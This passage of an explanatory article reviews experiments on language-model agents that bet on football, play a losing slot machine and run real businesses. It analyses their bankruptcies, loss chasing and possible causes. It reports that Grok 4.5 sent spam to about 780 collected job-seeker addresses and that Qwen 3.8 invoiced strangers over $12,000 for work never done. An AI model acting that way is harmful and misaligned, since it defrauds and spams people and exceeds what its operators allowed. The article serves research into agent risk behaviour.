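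Whether an agent used the Kelly rule did not determine whether it went bankrupt. GPT-5.4 usually staked a flat 4 to 8 percent of its bankroll instead and never went bankrupt. One GLM-5 run staked a quarter of the Kelly fraction and was broke by matchday 76.

### Bad forecasts and bad stakes

Grady and colleagues conclude that poor forecasting was the main cause of the losses, though poor risk management often made them worse. They measured forecasts by log loss (lower is better), which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

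Log loss has a direct connection to growth. Suppose a bettor divides their whole bankroll among the possible results in proportion to their own probabilities p, at odds that match the market's probabilities q and include no margin. If result x occurs, the bankroll is multiplied by p(x)/q(x). The average growth per bet is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]=\text{market's log loss}-\text{bettor's log loss}$$

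All five models had a higher log loss than the market on the bets they placed. The gap ranged from 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.080 for Kimi K2.5, and models with larger gaps lost more money. A bettor who staked everything in this way on GPT-5.4's probabilities would lose about 1.6 percent per bet, or 84 percent over the 115 bets GPT-5.4 placed in an average season. GPT-5.4 itself lost much less because its stakes were small.

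The opening match of one Claude Opus 4.6 run shows how a sound staking rule can fail. The agent's forecasting program gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40 percent chance of beating the reigning champions, Manchester City, while the odds implied 12.5 percent. At those odds, the Kelly fraction for a 40 percent chance is about 32 percent of the bankroll, and the agent staked roughly a quarter of that. If the market was right, the Kelly fraction was zero. Burnley lost, and with two other bets on the same match, the agent lost 13 percent of its bankroll on the first day. It later rebuilt its program to rely on the bookmakers' odds, and almost broke even.

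However, poor forecasting explains the agents' losses better than it explains why some lost everything. A bettor with no skill loses about 5 percent of each stake to the bookmakers' margin. If this bettor staked 2 percent of their current bankroll once per matchday, they would lose about 11 percent over the season on average and could not go broke. In one run, GPT-5.4 found that its forecasts were slightly worse than the market's and bet a penny on 60 percent of matchdays.

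An agent goes bankrupt only if it also bets as if its forecasts were good and keeps doing so after the results show they aren't. In runs where the agent adapted fully to new results, it lost 11.1 percent on average, compared with 70 percent in runs where it never adapted. Some of that difference may be due to model strength, since the stronger models adapted more.

Grady and colleagues also asked professional bettors to help write a 52-point checklist of good strategy. About 55 percent of the runs that scored 5 points or fewer went bankrupt, compared with about 8 percent of those that scored 11 to 18. Some of the points were for how the agent sized its bets, so some link with bankruptcy is to be expected. In three runs where Claude Opus 4.6 received the checklist in advance, it lost only 0.7 percent on average. Giving the model more than 30 research papers on betting did not help.

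### A slot machine that loses money

A simpler game can remove the difficulty of forecasting. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine that pays three times the stake 30 percent of the time. Each model starts with $100 and can stop at any time. A bet loses 10 percent of the stake on average, so the best choice is never to play.

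Every bet was $10 in half of the games, while in the other half the model could choose any stake from $5 to $100. Lee and colleagues combined these two rules with 32 versions of the instructions and had each model play each combination 50 times, for a total of 1,600 games per model under each rule.

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with a free choice of stake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
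| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |

A player who can bet $100 at once can go broke faster than one who bets $10. Lee and colleagues therefore ran four more versions with Llama 3.1 8B, each giving the model one more freedom than the version before.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Average stake | Average rounds | Bet again after first loss |
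|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game sets every stake at $70 | 2% | $68 | 1.0 | 18% |
| The model picks one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | $37 | 1.9 | 45% |
| The model picks a new stake every round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 15.9 | 100% |
| The same, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 15.1 | 100% |

Models went bankrupt far more often when they could change their stake from round to round, even though their stakes were then smaller on average. Lee and colleagues attribute this to loss chasing, which means betting more to win back what one has lost. In the main experiment, models that could choose their stake raised it, as a share of their remaining money, by an average of 58 percent after a loss. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10 percent because the balance had shrunk.

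Much of the damage may come simply from continuing to play, since anyone who plays a losing game long enough goes broke. A player with $90 who bets a fixed $30 every round has a 69 percent chance of going broke within 15 rounds of this game. Llama 3.1 8B rarely went bankrupt with a fixed stake because it usually quit after a loss or never played. Being able to change the stake seems to have kept it playing.

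Lee and colleagues tested whether the amount wagered explains the gap by comparing games in which both groups had staked the same total. The gap narrowed, but the models that could choose still went bankrupt more often in every comparison. Each group had only 50 games, and each difference on its own could have been due to chance.

### Goals, odds and examples

The instructions also had a large effect on how often models went bankrupt. In a second game, models chose between leaving with their money and taking one of three gambles, which all lose 10 percent on average but differ in variance. Telling a model to set its own target roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 percent. Telling it to maximize its reward made no difference in this game, though it raised the bankruptcy rate at the slot machine.

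Bold bets work best for a player who must reach a certain sum in a losing game, so having a target can make risky play reasonable. But that player should stop once they reach the sum. When told to set a target, the models explicitly raised it during play in about 25 to 37 percent of games.

Even when the instructions stated both the payout and the chance of winning, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 79 percent of games with a free choice of stake, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 32 percent. Telling the models what the odds implied helped more. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues told them that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once maximizes expected value. The bankruptcy rate with a free choice of stake fell from 32 to 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15 to 0 percent for Gemma 2 9B and from 82 to 47 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test,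 with or without the extra instruction.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction" only to describe behavior and do not suggest that the models feel craving. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The money was also imaginary, so a model may have treated the casino as a story in which the player is supposed to gamble. These results are therefore weak evidence about what current models would do with real money.

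### Real money, real customers

More recent tests have given stronger models real businesses to run. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". After 72 hours, the models had earned nothing and had spent a total of about $360, plus about $2,800 in computing costs.

Most of the agents chose to spend most of their time in a sleep mode. Two agents did real damage. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately.

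A fraudulent invoice costs almost nothing to send, and its main danger is a lawsuit or a closed account that could end the business. An agent that looks only at its bank balance ignores that danger until it is too late. This resembles the case of an objective that leaves out ruin, but here the objective was a sentence in a prompt, and nobody ran the same agents with a milder instruction.

The December 2026 results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* cover some of the strongest public models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules prohibited unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds.

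All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and lost the least, an average of $89 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, while Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256.

None of the businesses was ruined. The worst performer, a funeral-program business, lost $503, about half its capital, and together the businesses lost 18 percent of their starting capital. Many new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first 77 hours. The ranking favors inactivity, since an agent that spent nothing would have come first.

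Agents do better in businesses that are already set up. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, compared with $9,619 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Andon Labs also runs a real vending machine at Anthropic's office. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doesn't think humans could do much better, though he has an interest in saying so.

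### Is reward maximization to blame?

The bankrupt agents did not behave like perfect maximizers of expected money. A maximizer that knew the slot machine's odds would never have played, and the instruction explaining how to maximize expected value reduced bankruptcy. In the football season, a maximizer that trusted its own forecasts would have staked its whole bankroll whenever a bet looked favorable, but most agents staked far less.

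Weak forecasting accounts for many of the football losses, but not for bankruptcy at a slot machine with stated odds. Poor execution over a long task ruined at least one Kimi K2.5 run. It is less likely to explain the slot-machine bankruptcies, because there the model only has to choose a bet or stop.

Imitation of human gamblers is harder to rule out. Language models learn from text in which people chase losses, and some of the models gave similar reasons for their bets, such as needing to recover what they had lost. Lee and colleagues tested imitation by adding a sample game to the prompt, in which a player bet either cautiously or increasingly boldly. The bold example clearly raised the bankruptcy rate in only one of six comparisons with the commercial models, from 21 to 52 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lee and colleagues conclude that imitation explains little of the effect, but their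 test covers only copying from the prompt. A habit learned from training text could persist whatever example the prompt contains.

Lee and colleagues also studied the two models whose internal workings are public, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, by comparing their internal states before unusually bold and unusually cautious bets. Adding the difference to a model's state made it bet more, and removing it made it bet less. Researchers can therefore directly adjust the tendency to bet boldly, but the experiment doesn't show whether that tendency came from human text or from later training.

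Demands for profit can't be the whole explanation either. The seven agents of Bottleneck Labs had the same instruction, but one billed strangers for work it had never done, while another slept for more than 40 hours straight. When models chose among three losing gambles, letting them choose their own target did more harm than telling them to maximize.

Training rewards might contribute less directly. A model rewarded mainly for completing tasks could learn to keep acting when it should stop. That would fit the slot-machine results, but it fits the sleeping agents poorly, and none of these experiments tested it. The best reason to take training rewards seriously is still the result from much simpler learners, where changing the reward from wealth to log wealth turned a losing bettor into a winning one.

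### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these tests changed only the training objective. To do that, researchers could make three copies of one language model. They would train two on the same betting games for the same number of updates, rewarding one with the change in its wealth and the other with the change in its log wealth. The third copy would get no betting training.

The games have to be favorable, because at a losing slot machine both rewards favor not playing, and the two trained copies should learn the same thing. On the coin that gains 50 percent of the stake or loses 40 percent, the first reward favors staking everything and the second favors staking a quarter. The games should also be short, so that the first copy often encounters the lucky runs that make staking everything look attractive and doesn't learn caution by accident.

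The researchers would then test all three copies on new bets and vary the other suspected causes one at a time.

| Suspected cause | What to change in the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Nothing | The copy trained on wealth stakes far more than the copy trained on log wealth |
| Weak forecasting | Give the agent the true probabilities | Overbetting disappears in every copy |
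| Poor execution | Let a reliable program place the stakes the agent names | Accidental and forgotten bets disappear |
| Demand for profit | Replace it with a neutral request | Stakes fall in every copy |
| Imitation of gamblers | Test the model as it was before any reward training | It already chases losses |

More than one of these results could occur, since the causes can act together. For example, training on log wealth might lead the agent to bet smaller amounts only when it also knows the true odds.

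Stake size is a better measure than bankruptcy because each run provides many stakes but at most one bankruptcy. If 24 percent of runs go bankrupt, as in KellyBench, researchers would need about 160 runs with a change and 160 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the change halves the rate. Grady and colleagues estimate that one football season costs about $2,000 for a model like GPT-5.4, so each set of 160 seasons would cost about $320,000. A coin game would cost far less because each round needs only a short reply.
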